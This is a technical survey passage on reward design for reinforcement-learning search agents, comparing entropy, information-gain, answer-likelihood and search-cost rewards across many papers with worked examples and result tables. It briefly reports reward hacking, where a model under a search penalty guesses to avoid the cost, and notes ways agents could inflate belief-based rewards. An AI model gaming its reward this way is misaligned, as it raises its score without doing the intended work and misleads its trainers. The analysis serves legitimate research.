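In every row of Li and colleagues' results, the change in entropy was lower after good calls than after bad ones. But on search tasks, the Llama model's entropy rose very slightly even after good calls, which contradicts their conclusion that good calls consistently lower entropy. A reward for every fall in entropy would therefore miss many useful searches by this model.

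These figures measure how predictable each next token is as the model reasons, which is different from the entropy in the *Love Bites* example. A model can write very predictable reasoning that leads to the wrong city. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on problems with checkable answers, reports that token entropy often fell after tool feedback whether the final answer was right or wrong.

Li and colleagues avoid rewarding confident errors by multiplying the entropy signal by the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the reference answer. They tested two rewards:

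- Run reward = F1 × the share of tool calls followed by a fall in entropy. A run without tool calls simply receives its F1 score.
- Call reward = F1 × (1 + α) if entropy fell after the call, and F1 otherwise, where α is a fixed bonus.

Both rewards need a reference answer for every question but no retrieval labels. If the model's answer doesn't overlap with the reference answer, the reward is zero no matter how much the entropy fell.

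The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on two mathematics contests and three sets of multi-hop questions. With ordinary GRPO, it averaged 38.9% accuracy and 1.97 tool calls per question. The run reward gave 37.8% with 1.64 calls, and the call reward gave 42.4% with 3.99 calls. The gain from the call reward came entirely from mathematics. On the three multi-hop sets, where the model has to look up facts, it averaged 50.4% with either ordinary GRPO or the call reward. For a Llama model, the multi-hop average rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%. These results are weak evidence that rewarding a fall in entropy improves searching.

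*RAPO*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), tests more directly whether entropy should fall. During training, the program retrieves reasoning steps written by another agent and inserts them. After the first step, it chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to do so. The model therefore does not learn when to retrieve, but the researchers could still test different ways of scoring what it received. Their score is higher when entropy falls by a larger proportion and when it was high to begin with.

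With a three-billion-parameter model, this score raised average accuracy on five question sets from 31.1% to 35.8%. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a rise in entropy instead, accuracy fell to 29.9%. When they gave more weight to retrievals made at low entropy, rewarding a fall gave 29.3% and rewarding a rise gave 33.6%, which is better than using no retrieval score. Perhaps an already confident model gains more from material that makes it reconsider, as when it starts out sure of Manchester. Zhang and colleagues instead explain the poor results by saying that those variants reinforced the model's existing way of reasoning.

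RAPO also needs answer labels to compute the outcome reward, and it uses the retrieval score to scale the resulting advantage. When a retrieval makes the model more confident, the attempt receives a larger advantage if it succeeds and a larger penalty if it fails.

### Crediting feedback that changes the next action

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the output distribution to measure how much feedback changes what the model does next. Their agents mostly help users who leave necessary details out of their requests, for example by asking to book a flight "next week". The agent can ask the user a question or call a tool, and the user's answer or the tool's output counts as feedback.

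After the model takes its next action, the program calculates the probability of that same action twice, once with the real feedback in the text and once with the feedback replaced by the words "No information found." The reward is

(1/L) Σ [log P(token | history, feedback) − log P(token | history, placeholder)],

where the sum runs over the L tokens of the next action. The credit goes to the question or tool call that produced the feedback. The program does not need to sample any new text.

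This reward could measure the value of the first *Love Bites* search better than an entropy reward does. After reading that the album is by Buzzcocks, the model searches for the city where Buzzcocks formed. Suppose the tokens of that second query have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the page in context and −2.5 with the placeholder there instead. The first search then gets a reward of 2.0, even if the model's answers about the city have not changed. But if the page had named the wrong band, the model would probably have searched for that band instead, and the reward could have been just as large.

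Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Their proof compares the action's probability with its average over all the feedback the model might have received. The training program replaces that average with the action's probability given the placeholder, which can make the reward larger. A model that reads "No information found." may try a completely different search, so some of the measured change comes from the placeholder.

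They also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. If a user has one of eight equally likely goals and the first message gives no hint of which one, an agent must gain at least 1.56 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) to identify the goal 90% of the time. An agent that gains this much may still fail by using the information badly.

InfoPO adds this reward to an ordinary outcome reward and gives it more weight when the outcomes in a GRPO group differ less. In one set of experiments, the weight was 0.25 when all the outcomes were equal and about 0.13 when their standard deviation was 0.5. When a seven-billion-parameter model began training on UserGym, a collection of eight simulated tasks, all the outcomes were equal in 38% of groups, so only the information reward could distinguish the attempts in those groups.

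The information reward uses neither retrieval labels nor answer labels, but the outcome reward still requires a way to check the result, such as hidden tests for a program or a score from the simulated task. Kong and colleagues also trained models with the information reward alone. The table gives the average over all their tasks and the score on UserGym's search task, which was not part of training. The average includes some scores that can exceed 1.

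| Model and measure | Before training | Information reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search task | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 0.326 | 0.319 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-4B, search task | 0.444 | 0.425 | 0.849 |

On its own, the information reward helped one model a little and made the other slightly worse. Most of the improvement depended on checking whether the agent had succeeded.

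Kong and colleagues found that the reward separates useful actions from meaningless ones. On simulated customer service tasks, feedback from useful actions changed the next step by 0.380 on average, compared with 0.017 for meaningless actions. The comparison is evidence that empty feedback earns little reward, but it does not cover feedback that is informative and false.

### Favouring confident search decisions

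Wu and colleagues use the model's probabilities earlier, when it writes the search query. Their method, β-GRPO, measures the model's confidence in its searches by the lowest probability of any token in the run's search queries, including the tags around them. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and this probability is above a threshold β, which they set at 0.4, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the least probable token in a query has a probability of 0.35, the reward is 0 even if the answer is right. If a run has no searches, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

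The method needs answer labels but no retrieval labels. It does not measure whether the search changed the model's belief, so it rewards confidence in the act of searching. An entropy reward, by contrast, can be large only if the model was uncertain about the answer before the search.

Wu and colleagues based the threshold on a test in which they grouped five responses to each question by the model's confidence in its queries. They ran the test with four versions of Search-R1 on four question sets. The more confident responses were more accurate in ten of the sixteen comparisons, by at most about six percentage points, and equally accurate in the other six.

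A token can have a low probability even when the model is almost sure to search, because there may be several good ways to word the query or the query may contain a rare name. Copying the user's question avoids both problems, as when the trained model looked up Sul América Esporte Clube with a confidence of 0.99. Copying works for simple questions, but it would not produce the second query in the *Love Bites* example. Since one improbable token in any query loses the reward, the method probably also discourages long runs with many searches.

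In early experiments, models trained from scratch with this reward did not learn to search effectively. This may be because an untrained model's queries rarely pass the threshold, while answers from memory do not have to. Wu and colleagues therefore started from a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 model that could already search. Training it further with β-GRPO gave an average accuracy of 34.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 30.9% with an ordinary outcome reward. Over-search fell from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps, and the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave similar average accuracies of 34.1% and 33.6%.

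### Training without known answers

No published search agent appears to have been trained on a fall in entropy alone. The closest systems all also use known answers or a check on the result of the task. Researchers have trained models to reason without search by rewarding only low entropy, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), but that reward does not measure the effect of a search. The case for rewarding searches by entropy alone therefore rests on theory and on experiments that combine entropy with other signals.

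*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also trains a search agent without answer labels, but it rewards a run based on how well a second model can reconstruct the original question from the record of searches. The program first removes the final answer and replaces names in the queries with general tags such as "location", so that the agent cannot earn the reward by copying the question into a query. The second model then reconstructs the question from the masked queries and the retrieved passages. The reward is the similarity in meaning between its version and the original.

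An and colleagues report that this agent performed about as well as agents trained with known answers, and better than earlier methods that don't use them. They argue that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement between its attempts, do not directly encourage it to collect the evidence a question requires. Their reward does encourage this, but it does not depend on whether the evidence is true. Pages with the false claim that Buzzcocks were formed in Manchester would let the second model reconstruct the question as well as pages with the correct town, Bolton.

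## Rewarding a rise in the probability of the known answer

A reward that uses no known answers can favour a page with a false claim as strongly as a page with the truth. Developers can avoid this when every training question comes with its correct answer. They still compare the model before and after a search, but they score only the correct answer:

reward = log P(known answer | text with the search result) − log P(known answer | comparison context).

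The comparison context is the text without the search result, and each method builds it differently. This answer-likelihood reward is positive when the search makes the correct answer more probable and negative when the search makes it less probable. The reward is a difference between logarithms, so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A reward of 0.69 means that the probability doubled, whether it rose from 0.4 to 0.8 or from 0.01 to 0.02. If the reward were the difference in probability instead, the first rise would count forty times as much as the second.

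### Selecting tool calls that make text easier to predict

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a project at Meta, used this comparison to select training examples. A language model went through ordinary text and proposed places where it could call a tool, such as a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system or a calculator. A program ran each proposed call and kept it if

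min[L(no call), L(call without its result)] − L(call with its result) ≥ τ.

Here τ is a threshold, and L is the model's loss on the next five tokens in the text. This loss is a weighted average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, with the most weight on the nearest tokens.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City." Just before the nickname, the model could insert a question about Pittsburgh's other name or about the country it is in. Suppose the loss on the nickname is 2.0 without a call and 1.8 with the first question but not its result. If adding the result, "Steel City", lowers the loss from 1.8 to 0.4, the drop of 1.4 passes a threshold of 1 and the call is kept. The second question's answer, "United States", would hardly change the loss, so the program would drop that call.

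The middle term in the formula filters out queries that reveal the answer. If the wording of a call already makes the next words easy to predict, the tool's result adds little and the call fails the test.

Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the calls that passed the filter. They needed neither retrieval labels nor answer labels, because the next words of the text served as the known answer. The model also saw many passages without a call, which showed it where not to use a tool. But the filter used the model as it was before this training, so its choices could go out of date like any other retrieval label. The filter also judged each call separately, so the model did not learn to use one result to write the next query, as the question about the band behind *Love Bites* requires.

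### Counting the sampled answers that are correct

InfoReasoner turns the comparison into a reward for reinforcement learning. Its theory defines information gain as a fall in entropy, but Hu and colleagues train the model on

reward = log p(c* | question and retrieved documents) − log p(c* | question),

where c* is the group of sampled answers that mean the same as the known answer. The program samples and groups twelve answers for each context, as it would for an entropy reward. In the *Love Bites* example, where the correct answer is Bolton, the two rewards compare as follows.

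| What the model has read | Answers of "Bolton" | Entropy reward | Answer-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3 of 12 | | |
| The question and good evidence | 11 of 12 | +0.79 | +1.30 |
| The question and misleading evidence | 1 of 12 | +0.79 | −1.10 |

The last column is log(11/3) for the good evidence and log(1/3) for the misleading evidence. (The table uses shares of the samples for simplicity. InfoReasoner adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.)

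The reward also works for a model that starts out confidently wrong. Suppose only one of its twelve answers is Bolton at first, then six after one search and eleven after a second. The reward is log 6 = 1.79 for the first search and log(11/6) = 0.61 for the second, a total of 2.40. An entropy reward would total zero over the same run.

Both versions of the paper used the known answer in the training equation, but Hu and colleagues changed their description of the method in the revision. In the abstract, they replaced "manual retrieval annotations" with "manual intermediate retrieval annotations", which makes it clearer that the method avoids only labels for the steps in the middle of a run. They also removed the phrase "without access to ground-truth labels", which they had used to describe how the algorithm estimated uncertainty even though its inputs included the known answer.

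If none of the sampled answers is correct, the correct group is empty, so its probability is zero and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. The reward is infinite if the group is empty before the search but not after it, and undefined if it is empty both times. The published algorithm has no step for either case.

This would happen often. A model that gives the correct answer 5% of the time has a 54% chance of missing it in all twelve samples. Programmers usually avoid infinite values by replacing zero with a small number, but here the reward would depend heavily on the number chosen. If eleven of the twelve answers are correct after the search, the reward is 4.5 with a minimum probability of 0.01 and 13.7 with a minimum of one in a million. The reward for a correct final answer is only 1. The problem also affects the questions where searching matters most, because the model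 can hardly ever answer them from memory.

InfoReasoner combines the search rewards with an outcome reward:

run reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × average reward of the searches.

Two of the paper's examples show what the second term adds. In one, the question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The search returned a page about a song called "Instinct", and the model wrongly answered "No". The search reward was −0.915, which means the probability of the correct answer fell to about 40% of its earlier value. In the other, the model searched for the actor who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*. The documents pointed to Samuel L. Jackson and the search reward was +0.808, but the model still answered wrongly. An outcome reward would have given this run nothing, whereas InfoReasoner gives it 0.6 × 0.808 = 0.48, about half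 the value of a correct answer.

Hu and colleagues trained InfoReasoner on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and allowing at most two searches per run. On average across seven question sets, the smaller model matched the reference answer 34.6% of the time and the larger one 39.1%. The seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 33.7% in the same tests. That is a weak baseline, since Jin and colleagues reported 43.1% for a Search-R1 model of this size. The limit on searches probably explains part of the gap, because InfoReasoner's score on one multi-hop set rose from 30.2% to 39.5% when it could take four search turns instead of two.

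### Comparing each turn with the one before

Without sampling any answers, the program can add the known answer to the text and read off the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. This probability may be tiny but is never exactly zero, which avoids the problem of an empty group.

IGPO does this after every turn, where a turn consists of some reasoning, a search and its result. Wang and colleagues append a short sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the known answer in the usual tags. If the answer has L tokens, the score after turn t is

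s(t) = (1/L) Σ log P(answer token | run up to turn t, earlier answer tokens),

and the reward for the turn is s(t) − s(t − 1). The comparison context is therefore the same run, one turn earlier.

In the *Love Bites* example, suppose the score for "Bolton" is −2.5 at the start, −2.3 after a search that identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and −0.1 after a search for where Buzzcocks formed. The first search earns a reward of 0.2 and the second earns 2.2, although the model could not have written the second query without the first result.

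IGPO corrects for this by passing credit back to earlier turns. It standardises the turn rewards and the outcome rewards separately within a group of attempts, using the same formula as GRPO. Each turn then receives its own value plus the values of all later turns. The gains credited to the first *Love Bites* search would add up to 2.4 before standardisation.

Passing credit back also makes it harder to discourage a bad early search. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. Its three searches had gains of −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78, and it answered correctly. Wang and colleagues present the negative gain as a penalty for the first search, but the raw gains from that search onwards sum to +0.84, and the correct answer adds more, so the model may well become more likely to repeat it.

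The turn rewards are clearly useful when a run fails after a good search. Another question was whether *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer* had the younger director. The model's first search, for release dates, had a gain of −0.80, and its second, for birth years, had a gain of +0.42. The model then concluded that the director born earlier was the younger one. The outcome reward was zero, but the second search still received a positive reward.

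Wang and colleagues trained their models with live Google results, sixteen attempts per question and up to ten turns per attempt. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO reached an average F1 score of 60.2 on seven question sets, compared with 51.9 for one trained with ordinary GRPO in the same set-up. When they measured gains in plain probability instead of log-probability, the average was 59.4, so the choice made little difference to the score.

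They also offer a theoretical argument for the reward. In their account, some information is lost at each turn between the reasoning that a step requires and what the model writes, and these losses set a minimum rate of wrong answers. They then assume that turns with greater losses cannot earn as much expected reward, so a high total reward implies small losses and therefore a lower minimum error rate. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Even if it holds, a lower minimum does not guarantee fewer errors, since the actual error rate can stay well above it.

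Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, made the same comparison between successive turns in the game of Twenty Questions. Their method is called ΔBelief-RL. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a second language model answers them. After each reply, the program calculates the probability b(t) that the agent gives to the secret word, using the prompt "Is the secret" followed by the word. The reward for the turn is

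outcome reward + 0.1 × max[log b(t) − log b(t − 1), 0] + penalties,

where the penalties are for extra turns, repeated questions and wrong formatting. If a reply raises the probability of the secret word from 0.001 to 0.004, the middle term is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14.

Auzina and colleagues set negative changes to zero because training was less stable with them, so the rewards no longer add up to the overall change in belief. If the log-probability goes from −6 to −4, back to −6 and then to −4 again, the net rise is 2 but the positive changes total 4. An agent could in principle get more reward by letting the probability fall and then raising it again. The penalties discourage this, and in practice the trained agents asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less than agents trained with ordinary GRPO.

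The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on examples of good questions and then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 secret words. On 433 new words, the four-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of its games after training with ΔBelief-RL, compared with 24.4% after ordinary multi-turn GRPO and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model with about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4%. ΔBelief-RL adds the belief reward to ordinary GRPO and also compares attempts turn by turn instead of as a whole, so some of the gain over GRPO may come from the turn-by-turn comparison.

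The training also carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, where the agent could request information before naming the culprit, the four-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than that of the model trained with ordinary GRPO. On simulated customer service problems, the difference was 11.1 points. Neither task involves a web search, but both require the same skill of choosing a question whose answer will help.

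### Replacing the search result with random documents

IGPO compares the probability of the known answer between successive turns, so it rewards a rise from any cause within the turn. Suppose the model remembers, while reasoning about what to search for, that Buzzcocks came from Bolton. The probability of "Bolton" rises, and IGPO rewards the turn even if the search then finds nothing. Liang and colleagues object that this reward mixes the effects of reasoning, querying and retrieval.

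Their own method, IG-Search, keeps the reasoning and the query the same in both contexts and changes only what follows. After each search, the model writes a short summary of the documents. The program replaces the documents and the summary with a pair from a search for some other question, and does this three times with different pairs. The reward is

IG = log P(known answer | real documents and summary) − average of log P(known answer | random documents and summary),

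with each log-probability divided by the number of answer tokens. Random documents have about the same length and format as the real ones, so these features should have little effect on the difference.

In one example, the model had to name the father of "the father of modern experimental psychology". It searched for that phrase and found a page about Wilhelm Wundt that named his father, Maximilian. The correct answer's average log-probability per token was −1.82 with this page and −3.54 with random documents, a gain of 1.72.

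IG-Search gives this gain only to the tokens of the search query:

advantage of a query token = advantage of the run + 0.3 × IG / number of query tokens.

All other tokens keep the advantage of the run. Dividing by the length of the query stops the model from getting a larger bonus by writing longer queries. Before applying the formula, the program ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5, divides negative gains by ten and caps very large gains.

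If the Wundt query has six tokens, each receives a bonus of 0.3 × 1.72 / 6 = 0.086. This is small compared with a typical advantage. In a group where one attempt in four succeeds, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. For the tokens of an equally good query in a failed attempt, the bonus would raise this to −0.49, so training would still make the query less probable, but by slightly less. The bonus has its clearest effect when all the attempts succeed or all fail, because their advantages are then zero.

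Liang and colleagues trained on the same two datasets as Hu and colleagues but allowed up to five searches. Their three-billion-parameter models matched the reference answer on 43.0% of questions, averaged across seven question sets, and their best seven-billion-parameter model reached 47.9%.

CIGPO adds a frozen reference model to the comparison, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy learns. This model gives the same search the same score throughout training, so the policy cannot raise the score by changing its own probabilities. The disadvantage, as with Toolformer's filter, is that the score does not reflect what the policy has learned since. IGRPO and A²TGPO further refine answer-likelihood rewards.

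### Accuracy with and without the reward

The following results come from experiments in which the researchers compared their method with similar training that lacked the answer-likelihood reward.

| Method and model size | Measure | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoReasoner, 3 billion | Exact matches | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| IGPO, 3 billion | F1 score | 32.3 | 48.9 |
| IGPO, 7 billion | F1 score | 51.9 | 60.2 |
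| IG-Search, 3 billion | Exact matches | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| ΔBelief-RL, 1.7 billion | Games won | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| ΔBelief-RL, 4 billion | Games won | 24.4% | 33.7% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the rest of the training. IG-Search without its new reward already did better than InfoReasoner with its own, on the same seven question sets and with a model of the same size. IG-Search's basic training included summarising documents and a separate reward when the summary contained the known answer. Adding the answer-likelihood reward raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, perhaps partly because the summary reward already provided some of the same benefit.

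The largest gain was for IGPO's smaller model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to advantage collapse, which affects weaker models more.

### What the reward measures and what it credits

Each method measures the effect of one part of a run, but the tokens that receive the credit may belong to another part.

| Method | What changes between the two contexts | What receives the credit |
|---|---|---|
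| Toolformer | The tool's result, or the whole call | The call, as a training example |
| InfoReasoner | The retrieved documents | The whole run |
| IGPO | The reasoning, the query and the documents | The turn and all earlier turns |
| IG-Search | The documents and the model's summary | The query |
| ΔBelief-RL | A question and the reply to it | The turn in which the agent asked the question |

InfoReasoner comes closest to measuring the evidence alone. The program gives the model the question with the documents from one search and asks for a short answer, so the reasoning in the run doesn't affect the score. But the model also doesn't see the results of earlier searches. A page stating that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton is little help with a question about *Love Bites* if the model hasn't seen the page connecting the two. The reward for the second search may therefore be too small.

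InfoReasoner then spreads the reward over the whole run. In the example about *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the faulty reasoning after the search receives the same credit as the search. If the other attempts at the question scored lower, training would make both the search and the faulty reasoning more likely.

IG-Search gives the credit to the query, since the query determines which documents a fixed search tool returns. This credit doesn't exactly match the query's contribution, because the program swaps the model's summary along with the documents. A good query can lose credit if the model summarises the documents badly. The query also gets credit when the model picks out a detail that is easy to miss.

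In Liang and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was highest, at 43.0%, when only the query received the bonus. It was 42.2% when the reasoning before the query also received it, and 41.3% when all the tokens did. The gap between the first two results is small enough that it could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

IGPO's broader credit is an advantage in long runs, where a search may be useful because of what the model does next. A search that identifies a band can receive credit when the model later finds the band's home town. IG-Search's bonus gives no such credit, so the first query gets almost no bonus if the band's name barely changes the probability of "Bolton".

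### Questions with one short answer

Besides needing a known answer to every training question, these rewards work best when that answer is short and has only one correct form.

When a question has several correct answers, the reward can penalize a good search. HotpotQA asks "Who is the author of Childhood?" and gives Leo Tolstoy as the reference answer. During IGPO training, the model found a book of the same name by Nathalie Sarraute, and that search received a reward of −0.81. An outcome reward would also have marked Sarraute as wrong, but IGPO added a penalty for the search itself.

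Wang and colleagues saw this pattern often in the training data and consider it the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than ordinary GRPO. IGPO had a lower F1 score on 3.6% of the test questions and a higher one on 48.3%. They blame the data, not the method. That is fair for this question, which can't be answered without knowing which book it refers to, but developers who train on less tidy questions will run into the problem more often.

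Reference answers can also go out of date. If a dataset names a leader who has since left office, a live search that finds the new leader makes the reference answer less probable and earns a negative reward. The model would then learn to avoid the searches it most needs for current facts. Having the model search a stored copy of Wikipedia from about the same time as the questions during training reduces this risk, which is much harder to control with live Google results.

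Different wordings of an answer cause a milder version of the same problem. IGPO scores the exact words of the reference answer, so a model that becomes more likely to write "Bolton in England" may become less likely to write "Bolton, England". InfoReasoner handles this best because it groups answers by meaning. When a question has several accepted answers, IG-Search averages their log-probabilities. Averaging helps, but as the model puts more probability on one accepted form, the others become less likely, which lowers the average.

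A long answer, such as a report on a city's housing policy, may have thousands of good versions. The probability of one reference report would depend largely on its style and the order of its points, and a useful source might hardly affect it. Auzina and colleagues make a related point about tasks with several possible solutions, where scoring against a single reference could make a model's output less varied.

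### Learning when to search

A model receives an answer-likelihood reward only after it has searched, so when it answers from memory, the reward doesn't directly indicate whether it was right to skip the search. The model can learn that only from comparisons between its attempts with and without a search.

The comparison works well when the model needs the search. Suppose two of four attempts answer wrongly from memory, while the other two search and find a page that makes the correct answer much more probable. The attempts that searched receive a higher reward, even if one of them ends with a wrong answer, so the model becomes more likely to search on similar questions.

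This reward works less well when the model already knows the answer. Suppose all four attempts are correct, and the two that searched raised the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.99. With InfoReasoner's weight of 0.6, the gain of 0.04 brings the total reward for each of these two attempts to about 1.02, while the two without a search get 1 each. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 for the attempts that searched and −1 for the others, so training would push the model towards a search it did not need. If the documents had slightly lowered the probability instead, the signs would be reversed. Whether training encourages searching therefore depends on a small change in probability that has little to do with whether the search was worthwhile.

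IG-Search avoids this magnification because it adds its bonus after GRPO has standardised the rewards, and it ignores small gains. In the same example, the bonus would be zero for both searches, so the model would learn neither to make them nor to avoid them.

Standardising has a different effect in IGPO. The program subtracts the average gain of all the searches in the group, so a search that helps less than average counts against its turn. This somewhat discourages weak searches in a long run. On a question that needs no search, however, all the gains are close to zero, and about half of the searches will still count in their turn's favour because their gains are above average.

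The models seem to learn something about when to stop searching. After training with IG-Search, a model averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need a single fact and 2.4 on multi-hop questions. A comparable model trained without this reward averaged 2.0 and 2.3. Liang and colleagues conclude that their model learned "when to search and when to stop". The figures are better evidence that it learned when to stop than when to search. The model made fewer follow-up searches on simple questions, but an average of 1.3 doesn't show how often it answered without searching when it already knew the answer.

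## Rewarding correct answers and testing whether search was needed

An answer-likelihood reward measures how a search changed the probability the model assigns to the answer, so it gives only indirect guidance on whether to search. Developers who have the known answers can test directly whether a search was needed by having the model attempt the question without the search tool and checking its answer. On this view, training doesn't need a reward computed from the model's probabilities. It mainly rewards correct final answers and uses the attempts without search to identify searches the model didn't need.

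### Rewarding only the answer

Search-R1 is the simplest case, since Jin and colleagues used only an outcome reward. They gave no reward for correct formatting because their models already followed the format, and they did not train a second network as a judge because of the extra computation and complexity. In their prompt, they ask the model to search if it lacks some knowledge and allow it any number of searches. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar reward that combines the answer's F1 score with a format check. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers still train most leading search agents with only an outcome reward.

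Lin and colleagues list Search-R1 and ReSearch among the agents that learn to search only when their own knowledge is insufficient. Both agents' prompts include this instruction, but their rewards do not enforce it. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 80% of the time from memory and 85% of the time with a search. Attempts that search receive more reward on average, so training favours them, even though a hundred searches add only five correct answers. On questions the model always gets right, every attempt receives the same reward, so training on those questions does not discourage searching.

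Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, watched this habit form. They trained an agent with an outcome reward, and by step 50 almost none of its attempts were free of searches. The share of searches that it made after it had already found enough evidence rose to about half. They also trained three models this way and tested them on seven question sets. All three searched on every question that they could have answered from memory, and they averaged between 2.2 and 2.9 searches per question. (Only 13–16% of the searches in these tests counted as redundant, so the figure of one half from training probably rests on a different measure.)

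### Paying for searches

*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward if the model searched at least once and its answer at least partly matches the reference answer. If the model's answer is completely wrong but its notes on the search results contain the reference answer, the run earns 0.2.

When every attempt at a question is correct, GRPO magnifies this small bonus, just as it does a small gain in answer likelihood. The bonus therefore pushes the model to search on exactly the questions it can answer from memory.

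The bonus is the same for one search as for five, so it does not encourage additional searches. On three sets of single-fact questions, SIGHT's seven-billion-parameter model averaged 1.10 or 1.11 searches per question, which suggests that it searched once on nearly every question. Over seven sets, it matched the reference answer 40.7% of the time with an average of 1.59 searches, while Search-R1 matched it 38.1% of the time with 2.11. The lower number of searches probably comes from other parts of the method. During training, a program inserts a hint when the model repeats a query or when a search result makes the known answer less probable. SIGHT therefore uses the answer's likelihood to guide the model's attempts, but not to reward them.

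*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards a model for each search after the first, provided that it finishes with an answer in the right format. The answer does not have to be correct, so a model could earn this reward by searching several times and then guessing. Dao and Le trained a three-billion-parameter model on documents about a single space mission and tested it on 32 held-out passages. Accuracy peaked at 46.9% with the retry reward and 25.0% without it, a difference of seven questions, but later in training it fell to zero in both cases. Because the test was small and the training unstable, this is weak evidence for rewarding retries.

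### Charging for searches

Lin and colleagues describe two designs that discourage searching. R1-Searcher++ favours the correct attempt with the fewest searches. MAO-ARAG, a system of several cooperating agents, uses the answer's F1 score minus a cost as its reward.

A penalty for searching can easily suppress searches that the model needs. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to search calls, accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the number of searches dropped sharply. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model could avoid the penalty by guessing instead of searching.

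*Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced IKEA, which tries to prevent this by giving a correct answer a higher reward when the model searched less, and a wrong answer a slightly higher reward when the model searched at all. A run in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

| Searches in the run | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
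|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If every attempt in a group is correct, these rewards give a higher advantage to those with fewer searches, and if every attempt is wrong, to those that searched. Huang and colleagues kept the search bonus for wrong answers small to avoid encouraging too many searches, but when every attempt is wrong, GRPO's normalization gives a difference of 0.05 the same effect as a difference of 1.

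IKEA penalises searches equally whether or not the question requires them, and the penalty is large enough to favour guessing in some cases. A model that guesses correctly 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. If three searches raised its accuracy to 90%, its average reward would fall to 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Huang and colleagues tested what the model already knew when they prepared the training data. They sampled several answers to each question without search and called the question easy if at least one was correct, and hard otherwise. They then trained on equal numbers of each. The mix affected how often the model searched. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 0.49 searches when trained only on easy questions and 1.44 when trained only on hard ones.

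| Model | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3 billion | 45.9% | 1.64 |
| IKEA, 3 billion | 48.4% | 1.07 |
| IKEA, 3 billion, without the search terms in its reward | 48.6% | 1.86 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion | 45.0% | 1.85 |
| IKEA, 7 billion | 50.1% | 0.91 |

At three billion parameters, the reward's search terms prevented many searches but did not raise accuracy. The accuracy improvement over Search-R1 must come from something else, such as the balanced training data or IKEA's prompt, which encourages the model to skip searching when it can.

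The smaller model also did not learn to tell easy questions from hard ones. It averaged 1.05 searches on easy questions and 1.10 on hard ones, so it had mostly learned to stop after one search. The larger model averaged 0.67 and 1.14, which is better evidence that it had learned when to rely on memory.

When Huang and colleagues removed only the bonus for searching before a wrong answer, the smaller model searched less and its reported accuracy fell to 43.2%. That average includes a score of 0.21% on one dataset where the other versions scored above 20%. If this is a misplaced decimal point, the true average is about 45.8%, and removing the bonus lowered accuracy by roughly half as much as reported.

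### Charging only for unneeded searches

SAAS makes the charge depend on whether the current model needs to search. For each training question, the model makes eight attempts, four with the search tool disabled and four with it available. Tang and colleagues then sort the questions:

1. If at least two of the four attempts without the tool are correct, the question needs no search. Each search costs 0.05.
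2. If none of those attempts is correct but at least one attempt with the tool is, the question needs search. The program finds the correct attempt that used the fewest searches, and only searches beyond that number cost 0.05 each.
3. In all other cases the need is undetermined, and searching is free.

The reward is the answer's F1 score, minus the search penalty if the answer is fully correct. A wrong answer therefore gets the same reward however often the model searched, so the model cannot gain by giving up early on a hard question.

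Suppose the model searches three times and answers correctly. The reward depends on how its other attempts at the question went.

| Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Fewest searches in a correct attempt | Searches charged | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.85 |
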